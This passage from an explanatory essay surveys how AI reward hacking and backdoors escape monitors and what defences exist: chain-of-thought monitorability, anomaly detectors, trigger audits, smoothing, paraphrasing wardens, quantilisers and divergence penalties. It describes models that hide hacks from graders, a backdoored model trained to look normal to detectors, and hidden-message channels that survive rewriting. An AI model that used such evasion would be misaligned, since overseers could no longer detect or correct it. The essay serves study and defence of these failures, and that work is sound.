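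It is less clear how much harm this did. The affected episodes involved operating computer programs, office work and some science problems. One commenter on the essay argued that a grader for such tasks would check only whether the model had finished, but another replied that graders often take account of a stated intention to cheat. A later model, Opus 4.8, had much less exposure than Opus 4.7, yet Anthropic found no significant difference in how easy its reasoning was to monitor. The effect of exposing a chain of thought therefore probably depends on what the grader does with it, and in Google's run the grader penalised what a monitor would look for.

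Developers can also train a model to reveal more in its chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that encourages the chain of thought to keep as much information as possible about the model's output. The researchers first made models hard to monitor, for example by pushing them to write shorter reasoning or by penalising them when a monitor flagged their reasoning. The method then restored much of what a monitor could learn from the reasoning. On three safety tests, it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been made hard to monitor.

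### Missing concepts, missing data and inattention

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A monitor can therefore fail for reasons other than lacking the right concept.

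In the detection experiments, monitors missed cheating mainly because they lacked data. The judges on Terminal-Wrench had the same concept of cheating throughout, but their detection rate fell from 62 to 44 per cent when they could no longer read the agents' reasoning. In Google's run, anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the silent hacks, but Google's researchers could still count them by applying the ordinary concept of a shortcut to the solutions.

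The training accidents at Anthropic went unnoticed because nobody checked. The essay about them estimates that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the error. If 8 per cent of the examples were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. An earlier error had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so 100 random examples would almost certainly have missed it. For such rare errors, the essay suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

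Sometimes people don't check for an ability because no test for it exists yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because OpenAI had not yet published its test of that ability.

Failures caused by a missing concept are much rarer in this evidence. The closest examples are the few optimised prompts that produced hacking indirectly and the owl teacher's number lists. But these studies could hardly have found many such failures, because researchers calculate detection rates from runs labelled as hacks, and they can label only the hacks they recognise. Suppose that for every 1,000 labelled hacks, another 500 looked like honest work to everyone involved. A detector that caught 830 of the labelled hacks and none of the others would have a measured rate of 83 per cent and a true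 rate of 55 per cent.

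## Defences and their guarantees

Unlike the monitors in the last section, a few defences have mathematical guarantees, and some of these guarantees cover harms nobody has thought of. Defenders can record the variable a summary omits, disturb it so nobody can use it, or limit how hard the optimiser searches.

### Updating the score

A leakage contract records omitted variables once, by listing what a processor may reveal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to study repeated correction of a proxy score that omits things people value. At regular intervals, a person inspects the world, then gives the optimiser a new proxy score or switches it off.

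Inspection alone guarantees nothing, because between inspections an optimiser could destroy much of an attribute that the proxy omits for a negligible gain in the proxy. The only safe choice would be to switch the optimiser off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

The person must also choose the right attributes. The sensitivity of attribute i is

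(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or how much utility a little more of the attribute adds for each unit of resources it uses. Suppose the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as people do. Then, close enough to the present state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility.

On the recommendation site from the earlier example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the starting point of (3, 3, 6, 6), that is 0.167 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is right at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility peaks at 20. Switching the optimiser off at that point prevents utility from later falling to 14.1. If a person checks only when revenue and engagement have reached 6, diversity and well-being are by then the more sensitive attributes and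 should replace them in the proxy.

The guarantee also requires that each extra unit of an attribute add no more value, and take no fewer resources, than the one before, and that the J chosen attributes be strictly more sensitive than the rest. The optimiser must move slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood between inspections, and it must not stop the person from changing the proxy. The method therefore slows optimisation and requires the person's attention. If the optimiser can also hold attributes constant, the person can do better by repeatedly having it trade only the most and least sensitive attributes against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state.

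The method fails for unknown variables, because a person can't rank an attribute without knowing it exists. The English eye department could have added follow-up appointments to its target, because its doctors knew patients needed them. But no physicist could have taken the difference between the two kinds of argon into account before someone discovered whifnium.

### Detecting unusual activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid having to name the variable. A detector learns what a network's internal activity looks like on trusted cases and flags departures from it, leaving people to find the cause. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For activity h it is

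√[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where μ is the average activity on trusted cases and Σ records how its parts vary together. Imagine two internal values that average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 1, the distance is about 1. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, the distance is 4.5, although each value is quite ordinary by itself.

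Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Most of the detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the correct group. They then had to tell the groups apart on harder questions with new names. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best result from any detector:

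| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently in all three tasks, so each task contained a difference to detect. But in the population task, the mix of "true" and "false" answers changed sharply between the easy and hard questions, which may have misled the detectors. Running several detectors at once would have limited benefit, because those that read internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases.

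Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results on backdoors with a different method. They randomly nudge the network's weights many times and record how well the network still supports its original answers to a new input and to trusted inputs. If the new answer depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, support for all of them should rise and fall together. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to rely largely on weights that matter little for normal inputs, so support for its answers varies independently.

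On backdoored language models, this method scored at least 0.98. One of these models had learned to make its internal activity look normal when the backdoor was active. Detectors that rely on this activity scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on that model, while the new method scored 1.00. However, the model had learned to evade the older kind of detector and had not been trained against the new one. On image models, the method was much weaker when attackers had poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training pictures. It also needs many runs of the network and a set of inputs that people trust the network to process normally. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation and saving theirs for suspicious cases.

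*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor before anyone triggers it. An auditor trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and reads the prompts on which their activity differs most.

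One test model quoted Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Its triggers scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and related prompts that did not trigger it scored about 4 above. The related prompts matter because an auditor is more likely to have some of them than the triggers themselves. For a model that gave politically slanted advice only to people who said they worked for the federal government, the triggers scored just 7 standard deviations above. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to resemble the clean one more closely, but could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The test may overstate how well the method works, because they made sure the prompts included a few groups close to the triggers.

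These results are measurements without a guarantee, and unusual activity isn't the same as harm. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in robots that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that unfamiliar but legitimate tasks can look anomalous. But a hijacked robot may reach smoothly for the wrong object, with each movement plausible on its own. A detector will also accept a hack that is common in its trusted cases.

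### Randomised smoothing

Disturbing a variable can work even if nobody measures it. For adversarial examples, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and return the most common answer. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, p_B the share for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. No alteration smaller than

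R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, R is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small alteration barely changes the cloud of noisy copies. If 99 per cent of the original cloud falls in the region that the classifier calls "dog", much of the slightly shifted cloud must fall there too. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. With that boundary, an alteration of size δ lowers the share of votes for "dog" to

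Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the reverse conversion. An alteration of 0.5 still leaves "dog" with 91 per cent of the votes, and one of 1.16 brings it down to 50. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more than the shares of votes.

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with each number in the picture running from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 numbers by 8 grey levels each. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a picture can change each by less than one grey level. The ImageNet tests described earlier allowed four grey levels for each number, which can add up to a size of about 6. The certificate therefore covers every possible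 attack within its radius, but that radius is much smaller than the range researchers usually test.

Noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, the classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and could certify 49 per cent as correct at that radius. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. Certification is also slow, because nobody can compute the shares of votes exactly and estimating them takes many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 110 seconds for each picture, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong.

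*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network on the picture once and estimates mathematically how noise would change its answer. This reduces the computation needed for a certificate nearly tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices. The estimate treats most of the network as linear near the picture, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

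Other networks need no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) constrains each layer so that the network's output can never change by more than its input does. If such a network answers "cat" for positive scores and "dog" for negative ones, a score of 1.2 guarantees the answer "cat" against every alteration smaller than 1.2. The guarantee does not depend on chance and takes a single run of the network. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters certified 22.4 per cent of pictures at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier network of this type, but it labelled only 41 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The smoothed classifier of 2019 had already certified 37 per cent at that radius and labelled 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, though each of its certificates had a small chance of error.

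A certificate can also mislead people about what is safe. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it gives the distance to the nearest picture with a different label but does not show that the current label is right. A classifier that calls everything a cat would get a certificate for every picture. If an attacker has already turned a dog into a "cat", the altered picture may get a certificate too. The usual certificates also do not protect against other kinds of change, such as a slight rotation, which can alter many pixels by a large amount. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

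### Wardens who rewrite messages

A warden who suspects hidden messages can disturb them in the same way. Alice's four equally likely words for cold carry two bits each. Suppose the warden replaces a fraction r of them with a random choice from the same four. Bob then receives the word Alice wrote with probability 1 − 3r/4, and each of the other three with probability r/4. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the highest rate at which Alice can still send messages that Bob can read reliably:

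2 + (1 − 3r/4) · log₂(1 − 3r/4) + (3r/4) · log₂(r/4) bits per word

Alice's 40-bit message originally needed 20 words:

| Share of words the warden replaces | Capacity per word | Words needed for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 20 |
| Half | 0.45 bits | about 89 |
| 90% | 0.02 bits | about 1,960 |
| All | 0 | impossible |

Replacing half the words slows Alice down, but she can still communicate by repeating herself and using an error-correcting code. Replacing all of them closes the channel. More generally, a warden can read only a summary f(x) of each letter x, such as its meaning, and have a clerk write a new letter from the summary alone. Letters with the same summary then produce the same distribution of new letters. Bob can't learn which letter with that summary Alice wrote, so the method removes every channel in the wording, including those nobody has discovered.

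In practice the clerk will usually see the original letter and may copy some of its wording. People who paraphrase training data to remove hidden traits face this problem, and have had mixed results. Rewriting also destroys wording that matters, as in a contract or a poem. Alice can also move her message into something the warden preserves. She might agree with Bob that any mention of the weather means "tonight", or encode the message in the time she sends the letter.

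### Quantilisers

Limiting the search can protect variables that nobody has recorded or disturbed. Taylor (2016) proposed in *Quantilizers* that an optimiser should choose at random among high-scoring actions instead of simply taking the highest-scoring one. It starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as those people normally take in the same situation, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of these in proportion to how common each is.

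An action that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing a. With q at 0.01 and an ordinary expected harm of 0.0001, the expected harm is at most 0.01. Nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. A system that draws 100 ordinary actions and takes the highest-scoring one has the same limit, because it can't choose an action more than 100 times as often as it draws it.

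Limiting harm this way lowers the score. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve, the best 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping only the best 0.01 per cent raises this to 4.0, but multiplies the limit on harm by 100. A quantiliser also can't find a brilliant plan that ordinary actors would never try. The limit applies to each decision separately, so in the example, 100 decisions bring the limit on total expected harm to 1, which gives no protection if 1 stands for a catastrophe.

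The guarantee is also useless when ordinary behaviour is already harmful. If a third of the ordinary ways to meet the English ambulance target involved false records, all of the best 1 per cent might involve them too without contradicting the theorem.

### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Developers of language models normally use a softer limit. According to Wang and colleagues, standard training from human feedback maximises

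average reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is usually a copy from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's answers y of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. A quantiliser limits how much more likely any answer can become. The KL penalty limits only an average of logarithms, so a model can make a few answers enormously more likely at little cost.

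The danger depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. One answer in a trillion is then overrated by at least 10,000. A model that gives such answers once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, so even with a β of 100 the KL penalty would be just 2. People would see almost no benefit, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, answers this rare would be overrated by about 28, and giving them once in 1,000 attempts would raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

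*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. When errors are heavy-tailed, as in the first case, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet do hardly any better than it by the true standard. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the penalty can work as intended. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light tails, but rewards from other sources may not.

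Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL with the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. Squaring the ratio makes rare answers expensive. In the heavy-tailed example the χ² divergence is about a million. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and we measure gains in standard deviations, then

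true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

A quantiliser that discards only the worst fifth of ordinary actions has a χ² divergence of 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, its proxy gain is about 0.35, and at a correlation of 0.8 its true gain is at least 0.06. A quantiliser that keeps only the best 1 per cent has a proxy gain of 2.7, but the term subtracted from it is about 6, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. Strong optimisation may still help, but we can't establish that from a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour.

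Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for differing from a reference policy in how often it reaches each situation, as well as in which actions it chooses there. Small changes at every step can add up and take a system somewhere the reference policy almost never goes. In four realistic settings, including training from human feedback, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one, which compares only actions.

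Even an ideal penalty of this kind has no effect on a harm that needs no unusual behaviour. Alice's encrypted word choices have exactly the same frequencies as her ordinary ones, so a penalty based on those frequencies is zero whatever message she sends. Only someone who could compare her words with the secret message and the key would see a difference.
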